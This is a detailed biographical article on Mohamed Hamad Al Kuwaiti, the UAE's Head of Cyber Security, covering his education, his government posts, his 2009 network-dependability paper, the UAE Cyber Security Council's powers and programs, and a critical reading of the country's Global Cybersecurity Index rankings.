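# Mohamed Hamad Al Kuwaiti, Head of Cyber Security for the UAE Government: career, office and public statements

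## Education, research and first posts, 1999 to 2013

Mohamed Hamad Al Kuwaiti, an Emirati computer engineer and security official, has been Head of Cyber Security for the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) since 2020. He chairs the UAE Cyber Security Council, the federal body that sets the country's cybersecurity strategy and proposes cybersecurity laws. According to the World Economic Forum's official profile, *Mohamed Al Kuwaiti*, he is also managing director of the National Data Center, under the Supreme Council for National Security, the UAE's top national security body.

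The UAE is a federation of seven emirates (Abu Dhabi, Dubai, Sharjah, Ajman, Umm Al Quwain, Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah), each with its own ruler and local government. The federal government has a Cabinet and ministries, including the Ministry of Interior, where Al Kuwaiti once worked. Both levels have security bodies, so a federal cybersecurity chief has to deal with the emirates' authorities as well as federal ones. The World Economic Forum describes part of Al Kuwaiti's job as coordinating the two through a single platform that the Council builds and manages.

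His surname appears in English as Al Kuwaiti, Al-Kuwaiti and Alkuwaiti, and his first name as Mohamed or Mohammed, so searches for him in library catalogues or government lists need to include all these spellings.

### Schooling and degrees

Al Kuwaiti went to school in Al Ain, a city in the emirate of Abu Dhabi, and then to high school in the city of Abu Dhabi. The Gulf News reporter Al Hammadi writes in *The man steering UAE's stellar cybersecurity lead* that Al Kuwaiti won a scholarship to study computer engineering and moved to the United States, where the UAE military and embassy helped him settle.

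Al Kuwaiti earned his first three degrees at George Washington University in Washington, D.C., and later a fourth qualification from Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi. The best source for the first three is the author biography at the end of *A Comparative Analysis of Network Dependability, Fault-tolerance, Reliability, Security, and Survivability* (Al-Kuwaiti, Kyriakopoulos and Hussein, 2009), a survey article in a journal of the engineering association IEEE.

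- B.Sc. in computer engineering, 1999
- M.Sc. in telecommunications and computer networks, 2001
- D.Sc. in electrical engineering, majoring in computer networks and network reliability and security, May 2008
- International and Civil Security, Khalifa University, spring 2014

Al Kuwaiti's doctorate was a Doctor of Science in electrical engineering, but later profiles describe it differently. *Dr. Mohamed Al-Kuwaiti*, a speaker profile from the RSA Conference, a cybersecurity event, lists a Ph.D. in computer engineering and network security, and the World Economic Forum also lists a doctorate in those two subjects. American engineering schools treat the D.Sc. and the Ph.D. as equivalent research doctorates, so the different title does not inflate his qualification. The subjects listed in the profiles are closer to his specialization than to the field named in his degree.

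Khalifa University (2025) lists him among its spring 2014 graduates in International and Civil Security, and both profiles call that degree an M.A. By then he had joined the National Electronic Security Authority (NESA), the federal cybersecurity agency.

### At the embassy in Washington

Al Kuwaiti did his doctoral research while working at the UAE embassy. According to the 2009 biography, he started there in 2001, the year he received his master's degree, as an administrative attaché in the office of the military attaché, the officer who represents a country's armed forces at an embassy. He worked on several projects to design computer and communication networks. In 2006 he became assistant to the military attaché, with both administrative and technical tasks.

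The US State Department's *Diplomatic List* (2007), a register of foreign diplomats in Washington, supports most of this. It includes "Mr. Mohamed Hamad Alkuwaiti" as one of ten administrative attachés at the UAE embassy on 11 April 2007. A brigadier general was the defense, military, naval and air attaché, and another man was assistant military attaché. Al Kuwaiti's new role in 2006 therefore seems to have changed his work but not his diplomatic title.

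Later accounts of these years differ from the early ones and from each other.

| Source | Date of the account | Al Kuwaiti's early career |
|---|---|---|
| US State Department | April 2007 | Administrative attaché |
| Al-Kuwaiti and colleagues | 2009 | Administrative attaché from 2001, assistant to the military attaché from 2006 |
| RSA Conference | Before his 2020 appointment | "Diplomatic Attaché" |
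| World Economic Forum | 2022 or later | Began his career as "Defense, Air, and Naval Military Attaché" |
| Al Hammadi | 2025 | Returned to the UAE after his studies, joined the military, then moved into national security |

The two accounts written closest to the events, his own biography and a register kept by the host government, both describe him as an administrative attaché. "Diplomatic attaché" is vaguer but compatible with that. The World Economic Forum's version is hard to accept because it gives him, at the very start of his career, nearly the same title that the brigadier general held in 2007. Someone probably shortened "administrative attaché in the military attaché's office" and kept only the grander title.

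The Gulf News version is harder to judge because Al Hammadi gives no dates and leaves out the embassy job. Al Kuwaiti's own biography has no gap between his master's degree and his work in Washington, but if "his studies" means the doctorate, he could have gone home and joined the military in 2008 or soon after. The 2007 register is only weak evidence that he was a civilian. It gives a military rank for six of the ten administrative attachés and none for him, but it also lists the assistant military attaché as a plain "Mr."

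He had left the embassy by early 2009. His biography in the IEEE article includes his May 2008 doctorate and describes him as still working there, but the US State Department's *Diplomatic List* (2009), current as of 1 March 2009, does not include him.

### The 2009 paper

Al Kuwaiti wrote the IEEE article with Nicholas Kyriakopoulos and Sayed Hussein of George Washington University. Kyriakopoulos, a professor, also advised the State Department on arms control monitoring and critical infrastructure, and Hussein taught networking and security at the university. The three submitted the article in September 2006 and revised it in April 2008, so its preparation overlapped with Al Kuwaiti's doctoral research on the dependability and survivability of networked information systems.

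Al-Kuwaiti and colleagues compared the definitions, attributes and measures of five concepts that describe how well a system holds up. Engineers from different fields had developed their own terms for this, and by the 2000s they were applying all of them to the same networks. Someone who orders a "dependable" network may or may not want the same thing as someone who orders a "survivable" one, and a designer has to turn either request into measurable targets.

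| Concept | Meaning | Threats |
|---|---|---|
| Dependability | Ability to deliver the required services in a way that users can justifiably trust | Random faults, errors and failures |
| Fault tolerance | Ability to keep operating despite faults in hardware or software | Random faults, errors and failures |
| Reliability | Probability that a system works without failure for a whole stated period, if it worked at the start | Random faults, errors and failures |
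| Security | Protection against unwanted events or actions, including the preservation of confidentiality, integrity and availability | Deliberate, hostile acts |
| Survivability | Ability to fulfill a mission on time despite attacks, failures or accidents | Both random failures and attacks |

Much of the difference between these words is historical. Reliability is the oldest. Engineers first applied it to single electronic components, then to whole systems. Fault tolerance grew out of it, from the question of how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts. Survivability came from military communications networks that had to keep working after an enemy destroyed some of their nodes or links. Dependability arrived later as an umbrella term. Designers of older systems tended to add security after the rest was finished.

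The three authors concluded that, apart from security, the concepts are nearly synonymous. A system that performs "required functions under stated conditions" (reliability) is hard to tell from one that delivers "required specific services" (dependability). But they did distinguish reliability and dependability, which concern the likelihood that all of a system's functions work correctly, from fault tolerance and survivability, which allow for a system that loses some functions and keeps the rest. A survivable network may drop its less important services during an attack so that the essential ones continue.

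#### Random faults and deliberate attacks

Security stands apart because of what causes the failures. Components age and break at rates that engineers can estimate from experience, and this lets them treat the time of the next failure as a random variable. In the simplest case the failure rate is a constant, λ. The probability that the system runs without failure until time t is then

R(t) = e^(−λt)

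where R(t) is the reliability. Availability is a related measure. Reliability concerns an unbroken stretch of time, and availability the chance that the system is working at a given instant.

In an invented example, a network runs for 1,000 hours between failures and then needs 2 hours of repair. Its availability is 1,000 ÷ 1,002, or 99.8%, which means about 17.5 hours of downtime a year. If the failure rate is constant at one per 1,000 hours of running, the chance of a full week (168 hours) without a failure is e^(−0.168), or about 85%. The operator can use these figures to decide whether a second link is worth its price.

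No such figure can be derived for an attacker who chooses when to strike. The attacker can wait for the two hours when the network is under repair, or for the day when an outage would do most harm, and can repeat whatever worked last time. The record of past breakdowns is therefore a poor guide to attacks. Al-Kuwaiti and colleagues write that the probability of a threat is not a static function and that malicious attacks do not usually follow predictable patterns.

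They also considered the standard formula for estimating risk in money:

ρ = T × V × C

Here T is the frequency of a threat, V the probability that it will affect the system, and C the expected cost of the damage. The arithmetic is easy, but an analyst needs a value for every asset, a number for every threat and vulnerability, and knowledge of all the available controls. The paper describes these conditions as "difficult if not impossible to meet".

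A user may not be able to tell whether a router failure or an intruder caused a dropped connection. The operator needs to know because the remedies differ. Spare equipment helps when a router breaks, but an intruder calls for access controls, intrusion detection and perhaps an investigation. The two fields can still borrow from each other. The paper cites MAFTIA, a European project whose researchers adapted ideas from fault tolerance to detect attacks automatically, contain them and recover from them.

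#### Two kinds of measure

They concluded that no single kind of measure is enough to evaluate a complex network. Reliability, availability, maintainability and fault tolerance can be measured numerically, with figures such as the failure rate, the mean time between failures and the mean time to repair, so a designer can set targets and check them. For confidentiality, authenticity and most other aspects of security, the designer has to rely on qualitative means: management policies, cryptography, access controls and formal evaluation criteria. The paper added that a system can still be secured without numerical measures.

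The argument is sound but limited, because the article is a survey of definitions, with no experiment or data from a working network. The authors are also inconsistent about how hard attacks are to measure. They write in one place that probabilistic methods cannot model security threats at all, and in another only that accurate modeling is difficult. Their evidence supports the milder claim, and they acknowledge that researchers had built quantitative models of security for specific environments.

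They called the work a first step towards a unified design model, and left for later the task of linking what a user experiences to what an engineer can measure inside the network. The same three had already begun this task in *Toward A Reliable Network Design*, a conference paper from November 2007, where they expressed the reliability of an internet-type network through its quality of service, using measures such as delay and lost data. They pursued the idea in a related conference paper, *A framework for network reliability through QoS mapping*, which starts from the vulnerability of most infrastructures to disruption.

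### At the Ministry of Interior

After Washington, Al Kuwaiti worked for the federal Ministry of Interior. The World Economic Forum lists three posts under the ministry: chief technical analyst, operations director of the Counter Terrorism Center, and chief technology officer of the center. The RSA Conference mentions only "various positions" at the ministry and the center, which it treats as separate employers.

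Neither organization dates the posts or gives their order. He was no longer on the State Department's register by March 2009 and joined NESA in 2013, so he most likely held them in those four years. If he served in the military after his doctorate, as Gulf News reports, that service would have to fall in much the same period.

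## From NESA to Head of Cyber Security, 2013 to 2021

NESA was about a year old when Al Kuwaiti joined it in 2013. The UAE's president, Sheikh Khalifa bin Zayed Al Nahyan, had created it by Federal Decree-Law No. 3 of 2012, and it operated under the Supreme Council for National Security. *National E-Security Authority*, an article from about that time by the federal identity and citizenship authority (ICP), describes NESA's duties. It was to set security standards for networks and information systems, check that public and private bodies met them, and draw up a national plan against online attacks. It was also to fight computer crime, such as the theft of bank customers' PIN codes.

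### How NESA worked

In June 2014, NESA published its first national strategy, along with security standards and a policy on critical infrastructure. The press release, Zawya's *Details released of the NESA "National Cyber Security Program"* (2014), quotes NESA's Director General, Jassem Bu Ataba Al Zaabi, as saying that government bodies were now responsible for meeting the requirements.

The infrastructure policy gives the clearest picture of the agency's powers. The Supreme Council for National Security's *Critical Information Infrastructure Protection (CIIP) Policy* covers ten sectors, from banking and health to oil, gas and nuclear power, and sets out a cycle of four steps:

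1. NESA works with each sector's regulator and operators to identify the services that the country depends on.
2. Working groups trace the computer systems behind those services. The operators assess the threats to their systems, the regulators combine these assessments for each sector, and NESA combines the sectors into a national one.
3. NESA sets mandatory security requirements, and each regulator writes a plan for meeting them.
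4. The operators carry out the plan while NESA and the regulators monitor them.

NESA monitors operators first through their reports on themselves. It can then ask for evidence, commission its own tests and, in extreme cases, intervene directly when an organization's activities create an unacceptable risk to national security.

The risk assessments combine threat, vulnerability and impact, much like the formula in Al Kuwaiti's 2009 paper. The paper questions whether analysts could find all the numbers the formula needs. NESA only wanted to rank the risks so that it could put resources into the highest ones first, which does not require an exact sum of money for every loss. It is unknown whether Al Kuwaiti helped write the policy.

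### The Signals Intelligence Agency

NESA later became the Signals Intelligence Agency (SIA). Signals intelligence is information gathered from communications and electronic signals, so the new name suggests interception as well as defense. The change probably came by about 2019. The RSA Conference profile, written before Al Kuwaiti's 2020 appointment, already uses the new name and credits him with 18 years of experience, which dates the profile to 2019 if the count starts with his embassy job in 2001. The press kept using the old name long afterwards.

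In *Inside the UAE's secret hacking team of American mercenaries* (2019), Christopher Bing and Joel Schectman of Reuters linked NESA to Project Raven, a secret program in which former US intelligence operatives helped the UAE spy on other governments, militants and human rights activists. Anwar Gargash, then minister of state for foreign affairs, responded that the UAE had a "cyber capability" but did not target American citizens or friendly countries.

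The profiles, government documents and news reports on Al Kuwaiti's career do not connect him with this work. His employment at the agency is not evidence that he took part in it.

### His title at NESA

Al Kuwaiti was most likely NESA's executive director of government operations, one of several executive directors below the head of the agency. He took up this post after joining NESA in 2013, according to *H.E Mohammed Hamad Al Kuwaiti*, a profile by the Abu Dhabi think tank Trends Research and Advisory.

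Other sources make him sound like the head of the whole agency. The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, called him NESA's former "executive director" in July 2020. Trends Research and Advisory also calls him the agency's "Executive Director", in the same profile that gives the longer title.

But the head of NESA was called director general, the title under which Al Zaabi signed the infrastructure policy. The RSA Conference calls Al Kuwaiti "an Executive Director" of the SIA, which suggests that there were others. The longer title is also easy to shorten to the grander one, as probably happened with Al Kuwaiti's embassy post. Al Zaabi's signature only shows who was in charge around 2014, so Al Kuwaiti could have been promoted later, but there is no good evidence that he was.

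He also advised the agency on analysis and cybersecurity and taught as an adjunct professor at Khalifa University and the National Defense College in Abu Dhabi.

It is unclear when he left NESA. The National wrote in July 2020 that he was "previously" there, but *UAE Government Reshuffle*, an analysis published the same week by the consultancy Albright Stonebridge Group, described him as still serving there alongside his new job. As late as March 2022, *Cybersecurity is integral pillar of digital transformation, says UAE official* (Cabral, 2022) called him both the UAE's head of cybersecurity and executive director of NESA. He may have held both posts at once, or journalists may have kept copying an old biography.

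### The appointment of July 2020

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, announced Al Kuwaiti's appointment on Twitter on 5 July 2020, as part of a large restructuring of the federal government. The pandemic had hit oil, travel and trade, and in May the prime minister had promised a review of how the government worked. He merged several ministries, planned to merge about half of the federal authorities with each other or with ministries, and gave the new government one year to meet its priorities.

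Half of the government's service centers were to become digital portals within two years, which made more of the state's daily business depend on secure networks. The prime minister gave much the same reason for the new post. Reynolds, in *UAE Cabinet reshuffle appoints new ministers and merges departments*, quotes him as calling the safety of digital government a vital part of national security and saying that protecting the country's digital borders "is as important as protecting our land".

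The official list of the new government, in Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet ministers take their oath before Mohammed bin Rashid*, has 39 names. The first 33 are the prime minister and the other ministers. The last six come under the heading "CEOs of UAE Government":

- Mohammed Sultan Al Obaidli, Head of Legal Affairs
- Mohammed Hamad Al-Kuwaiti, Head of Cyber Security
- Saeed Al-Attar, Head of Government Media Office
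- Huda Al Hashemi, Head of Government Strategy and Innovation
- Hamad Al-Mansoori, Head of the Digital Government
- Mohammed bin Taleya, Head of Government Services

Al Kuwaiti therefore joined the top level of the federal government without becoming a minister. At least five of the six, including him, came from senior government jobs. Al-Mansoori, who had run the telecommunications regulator, was to build a single portal for all government services. Al Kuwaiti was responsible for cybersecurity across the government.

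### Attacks on the UAE after the agreement with Israel

Al Kuwaiti's first widely reported statements in office concerned Israel. The UAE agreed in August 2020 to establish formal relations with Israel, and the two governments signed the agreement at the White House on 15 September. Nine days later, Al Kuwaiti appeared at an online Tel Aviv University conference with Yigal Unna, head of Israel's National Cyber Directorate.

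Unna told him the two countries faced the same threats. According to Reuters' *Israeli and Emirati cyber chiefs discuss shared threats and joint moves* (2020), Al Kuwaiti said the UAE could face online sabotage, including ransomware (malware that encrypts files so the attacker can demand payment), as it put more services online. He proposed international cooperation and joint exercises, and said Israel's technology would help. The Jerusalem Post reported that he said Israeli intelligence sharing was already helping the UAE deter and resolve hacking attempts.

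His remarks on 6 December drew more attention. He made them in an interview with Dan Murphy of the American broadcaster CNBC at the Gulf Information Security Expo and Conference in Dubai, which was held alongside the technology fair Gitex. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE to host Israeli business, tech and investor delegation* (2020) also listed him as a speaker at a UAE-Israel summit on the digital economy at the same fair.

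"There is a cyber pandemic, not only a biological pandemic," he said, according to CNBC. Cyberattacks on the UAE had risen by at least 250% that year. Gulf News, which has the fullest account, reports that he attributed the rise to schools and workplaces moving online before their equipment and habits were ready. Finance was among the most attacked sectors, and health was also a target. Phishing, in which an attacker poses as a trusted sender to steal passwords or card numbers, was the most common method, followed by ransomware.

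The 250% figure is hard to interpret because Al Kuwaiti did not define "attacks", give any counts or say whether any of the attacks had succeeded. It means there were at least 3.5 times as many attacks in the later period as in the earlier one. Murphy had just cited UAE government data showing that cybersecurity incidents had doubled in the past year. The two figures could both be right if "attacks" include failed attempts and "incidents" only the more serious cases.

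He said that establishing ties with Israel had brought new attacks on the UAE, some on the financial sector. Reports differ on the word he used for the attackers. CNBC and The National's *UAE was hit by spate of cyber attacks after Israel deal* have "activists", while Gulf News has "actors", a word that security officials also use for hostile states. Al-Monitor's *Cyberattacks in UAE up 250% during pandemic, Emirati cyber chief says* (2020) attributed part of the 250% rise to the agreement. That reading is plausible, but in the other reports he links the rise to life online and treats the Israel-related attacks as a separate problem, without giving a figure for them.

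The reports also differ about Iran. In Gulf News he calls it the region's main source of advanced persistent threats, attacks in which skilled hackers enter a system and stay there for a long time. CNBC quotes a weaker statement, that attacks came from the whole region, "but one is Iran". In The National he says only that many attacks in the region traditionally originate there, without saying who is behind them. These are different accusations, because an attack launched from Iran may not be the work of the Iranian government. He presented no technical evidence for any of them. Iran's foreign ministry and its mission to the United Nations did not answer CNBC's request for comment, and Iran has said that it is a victim of hacking too.

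Murphy also asked about internet calls. The UAE blocked voice and video calls on WhatsApp and FaceTime, so residents typically had to use paid services from the state's telecoms companies. It had, however, opened Microsoft Teams, Zoom and Skype for Business for remote work and study. Al Kuwaiti said that WhatsApp had already been open for a short test and still had to meet some regulations, which he did not specify, but he was optimistic about 2021.

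### The founding of the Cyber Security Council

On 29 November 2020, a week before that interview, the Cabinet approved the creation of the UAE Cyber Security Council. Al Kuwaiti had by then been Head of Cyber Security for almost five months without a council to chair. The Jerusalem Post had already called him "Head of NCSC" in September. If the initials stand for National Cyber Security Council, the name CNBC used in December, either someone was using the title before the council was approved or the newspaper made a mistake.

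Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves UAE Environment Policy, UAE Cybersecurity Council* (2020) confirms the date of the Cabinet meeting, which also dealt with matters as varied as passports and fire detectors. The state news agency's report, carried in Sharjah 24's *VP approves Env. Policy, Cybersecurity Council, Nat'l Media Team* (2020), lists the Council's tasks:

- develop a comprehensive national cybersecurity strategy
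- create a safe and strong cyber infrastructure
- contribute to a legal and regulatory framework covering all types of cybercrime
- secure existing and emerging technologies
- establish a national plan for responding to cyber incidents quickly and in a coordinated way

NESA had already worked on some of this. In 2012 it was told to draw up a national plan against attacks, and in 2014 it published a national strategy. The Council brought federal and local authorities together under one chair and gave the Head of Cyber Security a formal role in proposing laws.

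The Cabinet made whoever is Head of Cyber Security the chairman, and the UAE Government repeats this rule on its official website. Al Kuwaiti became chairman because he already held that office, and a successor would take over both roles.

The Council drafts laws and submits them to the Cabinet, which decides whether to approve them, The National reported in January 2021. For example, the Cabinet issued Cabinet Resolution No. 13 of 2023, on a committee to combat cyber threats and malicious software, on a proposal from the Head of Cyber Security. His formal power over legislation is therefore narrower than the World Economic Forum suggests when it credits him with "legal authority over all aspects" of securing the nation's cyberspace.

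The Council first met on 28 January 2021, online. Al Kuwaiti chaired the meeting, and representatives of federal and local authorities attended. The agenda, reported in Sharjah 24's *UAE Cybersecurity Council holds first meeting remotely* (2021), closely followed the Cabinet's list. The members discussed the national strategy, the response plan, emergency handling and plans for the period after the pandemic. They also assessed the country's readiness for an attack and reviewed a framework for sharing cybersecurity information with other authorities at home and abroad. The state news agency reported the topics but no decisions.

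The third meeting took place in person at the Armed Forces Officers Club in Abu Dhabi on 29 March 2021, according to the newspaper Al Khaleej (2021). The members again reviewed the response plan, and Telecom Review reported that they heard about progress in modernizing it. The Cabinet approved a National Cybersecurity Strategy in February 2025, more than four years after it had given the Council the task of developing one.

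## The Council's record, its rankings and his honours, 2021 to 2026

### Legal powers

The most detailed legal text on Al Kuwaiti's powers is the UAE Cabinet's *Cabinet Resolution No. (13) of 2023* (2023), which the prime minister issued on 2 March 2023. It makes the Head of Cyber Security chairman of a Cyber Threats and Malicious Software Committee. Nine agencies have one representative each:

- Supreme Council for National Security
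- Ministry of Defence
- Ministry of Interior
- Ministry of Justice
- Federal Public Prosecution
- Signals Intelligence Agency
- Telecommunications and Digital Government Regulatory Authority
- Abu Dhabi Digital Authority
- Dubai Electronic Security Centre

Al Kuwaiti had worked for two of these, the Ministry of Interior and the SIA. Abu Dhabi and Dubai are the only emirates with agencies on the list.

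The committee studies and proposes laws on cyber threats and coordinates protection and support for victims. It reports on the methods the UAE uses against attacks and keeps a single national record of threats and malware. It takes and follows up on complaints from federal and local authorities, and runs conferences and training.

The committee's strongest power is over other government bodies. Any federal or local government agency that faces a cyber threat must notify the committee "as soon as possible" and cooperate in carrying out its instructions, so Al Kuwaiti's committee can direct an emirate's own agencies during an attack. But the resolution sets no specific deadline and no penalty for failing to notify it, and the duty does not apply to private companies.

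Al Kuwaiti's authority inside the committee is also limited. He appoints its members, but the agencies nominate them. The committee answers to the Deputy Prime Minister and Minister of the Presidential Court, who can add agencies, assign new tasks and decide how the committee shares its results at home and abroad. The Presidential Court also funds its work.

The resolution gives the committee none of NESA's old powers over critical infrastructure operators, and it is unclear whether those powers stayed with the SIA or passed to the Council.

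The resolution does not mention the Council. Its preamble cites the Constitution, a 1972 law on ministries and a 2004 law on the Presidential Court, but no earlier law on the Council or the office of Head of Cyber Security. An unpublished decision could give him more power, but the published ones let him coordinate, propose laws and instruct government agencies that come under attack. The World Economic Forum's phrase "legal authority over all aspects" fairly describes the range of subjects he deals with, but not his powers.

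### The Council's programs

State media reported the Council's reviews of the national incident response plan in 2021 but did not describe the plan. The duty to notify the committee should make any such plan easier to carry out, because nobody can coordinate a response to an attack that the victim has kept quiet about.

More is public about Cyber Pulse, the Council's awareness campaign. It teaches residents about the effects of cyberattacks and how to protect themselves and their families, according to the trade outlet EC-MEA. Al Hammadi adds that the campaign is for leaders as well as students, and that Al Kuwaiti's team works with the Ministry of Education to bring cybersecurity into school curricula. The school work is more unusual. The *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024* (2024), a report by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, counts 152 countries with awareness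 campaigns for the general public, but only 61 that teach cybersecurity in primary schools and 68 in secondary schools.

It is hard to tell how well the campaign works. EC-MEA credits Al Kuwaiti with more than 500 lectures, workshops and conferences in ten years, and with reaching more than five million people through social networks, conferences and other channels. These figures don't measure what people did afterwards. ITU warns that likes, shares and comments may be a poor guide to whether an awareness campaign changes behavior.

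EC-MEA also writes that phishing, identity theft and other common attacks fell markedly after he introduced preventive measures during the pandemic. It gives no figures, and the claim is hard to reconcile with his statement in December 2020 that attacks had risen sharply that year. Attacks may have fallen later, but confirming this would require data from 2021 or 2022.

The Council's drills and contests have set several Guinness World Records. The World Economic Forum lists three:

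- the most users in a "capture the flag" competition, in which contestants solve security puzzles or break into practice systems to find hidden pieces of text
- the largest bug bounty competition, in which contestants earn rewards for reporting flaws in software
- the largest cyber drill, a rehearsal of the response to an attack

In 2025 the Council and ITU ran a Global CyberDrill at the Gulf Information Security Expo and Conference (GISEC). The event set eleven Guinness records, including one for the most nationalities, 126, according to ITU's *Key Insights*. Large drills give many people practice and let teams from different countries meet before they need each other's help. But the records are for size, and a small exercise with realistic attacks on a hospital or a power company could teach its participants more.

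The Council has also signed partnerships with local and foreign cybersecurity companies, and the UAE has made agreements with other governments on sharing information, training and legal assistance. The World Economic Forum credits Al Kuwaiti with a leading role in this work, but does not name the companies or give the terms.

### The UAE in the Global Cybersecurity Index

The achievement that profile writers cite most often is the UAE's rise in the Global Cybersecurity Index (GCI), ITU's periodic assessment of countries' commitment to cybersecurity, but they give different rankings. The World Economic Forum says the country rose 42 places, from 47th "in the previous assessment" to 5th. Al Hammadi says it ranked 48th when Al Kuwaiti took charge, then 37th, and eventually reached "the top position". Bitcoin MENA's *H.E. Dr. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti*, a speaker profile from a cryptocurrency conference,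 places it "among the top-ranked countries" in 2024.

The index has had five editions. The results below come from ABI Research and ITU's *Global Cybersecurity Index* (2014); ITU's *Global Cybersecurity Index 2017* (2017) and *Global Cybersecurity Index 2018* (2018); The National's *UAE ranks fifth in global cybersecurity index* (2021); and the 2024 report.

| Edition | Data collected | UAE's result | Countries with a higher score |
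|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 2013–2014 | 17th (0.353 out of 1) | 64 |
| 2017 | 2016 | 47th (0.566 out of 1) | 52 |
| 2018 | 2017–2018 | 33rd (0.807 out of 1) | 34 |
| 2020 | 2020 | 5th | At least 4 |
| 2024 | 2023–2024 | Tier 1 (95 to 100 out of 100) | No ranks |

The last column differs from the rank because countries with equal scores share a rank and the next country takes the next number. If two countries tie for first, the next is second, not third. Ties were so common in 2014 that the UAE ranked 17th with 64 countries ahead of it, so its apparent fall to 47th in 2017 was a small improvement.

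The World Economic Forum gives the correct ranks for 2017 and 2020 but leaves out the edition between them. The "previous assessment" before 2020 ranked the UAE 33rd, so the country rose 28 places. EC-MEA dates the two ranks correctly, but it too attributes the whole rise to his leadership. The state news agency wrongly reported in 2021 that the UAE had "jumped 33 places", probably because it mistook the old rank for the size of the rise.

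Al Hammadi's 48th and 37th do not match any edition. They may be slips for 47th and 33rd.

#### Is the UAE first?

ITU replaced country rankings with five tiers in the 2024 edition, after its member states recommended the change. ITU's *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024 Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) defines Tier 1, called "role-modelling", as scores of 95 and above. The National's *UAE ranked as role model for cybersecurity in global report* (2024) notes that the UAE shares this tier with 45 other countries, including Saudi Arabia, Oman, Qatar and Bahrain.

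The state news agency went further, reporting in Aletihad's *UAE leads globally in cybersecurity, earning 'Pioneering Model' title* (2024) that the UAE had met all 80 of the index's criteria, a score of 100%. Saudi Arabia also scored 100 out of 100, according to the Saudi National Cybersecurity Authority's *Saudi Arabia Named 'Role-modelling' in the UN Global Cybersecurity Index* (2024), which counts 83 indicators rather than 80. The UAE was therefore in the top tier, but it was first only in the sense that it shared a perfect score.

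There is no newer edition, but ITU began work on the sixth in 2026. In an April circular, *Invitation to join the Expert Group of the sixth edition* (2026), it asked governments to nominate experts and gave late 2027 as the tentative release date.

#### How much of the rise belongs to him

Much of the UAE's improvement came before Al Kuwaiti took office. Its score rose by 0.241 between the 2017 and 2018 editions, from 0.566 to 0.807, leaving at most 0.193 to gain in all later editions. ITU changes the questions and their weights each time, so scores from different years are only roughly comparable, but the largest rise clearly came when he was one of several executive directors at NESA. He may have contributed to it in that role.

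ITU invited countries to take part in the 2020 edition from January 2020, six months before he became Head of Cyber Security, and collected the data that year, according to ITU's *Global Cybersecurity Index Frequently Asked Questions* (2021). The Cabinet did not approve the Council until 29 November. Many of the laws and institutions behind the UAE's answers must have predated both his appointment and the Council. Countries could review and approve their answers before ITU finalized them, so the UAE may have added his new post or the Council to its evidence, but outsiders cannot check because ITU keeps countries' supporting documents confidential. ITU later corrected some country profiles in that edition, but the scores did not change, according to ITU's *Global Cybersecurity Index* (2021).

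The 28-place jump also exaggerates the UAE's improvement. ITU warns that ranks are "highly sensitive to small changes in scores", and the leading countries had similar scores. In 2018, the UAE scored only 0.124 below the United Kingdom, which ranked first.

The 2024 result is better evidence for his record. ITU collected all the data in 2023 and 2024, when he had been in office for more than two years, and the state news agency named the Council as the UAE's representative in the process. In *UAE solidifies its position as cybersecurity powerhouse in 2024*, Alzaabi (2024) also presents the result as a milestone for the Council. But other countries improved too, with the average score rising 27% between the 2020 and 2024 editions.

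#### What the index measures

ITU asks each government about five areas: laws, technical capacity, national organization, training and awareness, and cooperation. A country gets a full point, half a point or nothing for each question, depending on the evidence it submits. ITU checks the evidence and combines the points in a weighted average. About 90% of the experts who proposed the weights for the 2024 edition worked for governments.

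The questions are about whether a measure exists. One supporting document, such as a law, a website or a video, can be enough for full marks. In the legal section, ITU does not assess how a law is applied or what effect it has, so an unenforced cybercrime law can earn as many marks as an enforced one. The Council's programs fit this method well, since ITU counts awareness campaigns, school curricula, drills, partnerships and international agreements.

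A high score therefore does not show that a country is safe. ITU gives "A country that scores high in the GCI is more cybersecure" as an example of an incorrect statement. The 2024 index puts Israel, whose technology Al Kuwaiti had said would help the UAE, in Tier 2 with Canada and Switzerland, below Bangladesh and Ghana. It would be odd to conclude that Israel has weaker cyber defenses than Bangladesh or Ghana.

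The index is still useful for its intended purpose of showing governments what they lack. A country without a cybercrime law or a national response team is likely to struggle when an attack comes. The UAE's result is good evidence that it has built the institutions ITU recommends. Judging how well they work would require other data, such as how often attacks succeed, how quickly operators detect them and how long services take to recover.

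### International roles

Bitcoin MENA describes Al Kuwaiti as co-chair of the Counter Ransomware Initiative and vice chair of OIC-CERT, but the World Economic Forum says the UAE holds both positions.

The White House launched the Counter Ransomware Initiative, a coalition of governments that cooperate against ransomware. The coalition had 37 partners when the World Economic Forum wrote its profile. The UAE co-chairs its information-sharing committee. Sharing information is important because criminals often use the same tools in many countries, so a warning from one victim can protect others.

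OIC-CERT is the computer emergency response team of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, an association of mostly Muslim-majority states. Its members elected the UAE as vice chair in 2022, during a regional cybersecurity week for Arab and OIC countries. Al Kuwaiti may well represent the UAE in both bodies as its cybersecurity chief, which would explain the wording in his speaker profile. But the UAE would presumably keep the offices if he left his post.

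He has also represented the country at two regional bodies for ministers, although he is not a minister. The first was the cybersecurity committee of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC), a bloc of six Gulf monarchies. The committee held its first meeting in Riyadh in October 2022. Gulf Today reports that he proposed a joint GCC cybersecurity center, a clear approach to identifying threats and a multi-level response to them. The participants also launched the first Gulf cybersecurity exercise. Majed bin Mohammad Al-Mazyed, of Saudi Arabia's National Cybersecurity Authority, chaired the meeting.

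The second was the Arab Cybersecurity Ministers Council, which first met on 22 and 23 December 2024, also in Riyadh, under the Arab League. Aletihad's *UAE participates in first meeting of Arab Cybersecurity Ministers Council in Riyadh* (2024) reports that the UAE Cyber Security Council represented the country and Al Kuwaiti spoke for it. He told the meeting that no country could face cyber threats alone and called for a unified Arab strategy. Neither report mentions him holding an office in these bodies.

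### Awards

| Award | Giver | Year | Recipient | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Professional Award for Europe, the Middle East and Africa | (ISC)², an association that certifies security professionals | Not stated | Al Kuwaiti | Developing the UAE's cybersecurity |
| Global Leadership Award | Cybersecurity Excellence Awards | 2023 | Al Kuwaiti | Awareness, training and international cooperation |
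| Ethical Dimensions of the Information Society award | ITU | 2023 | Cyber Pulse | Helping to carry out the goals of the World Summit on the Information Society |
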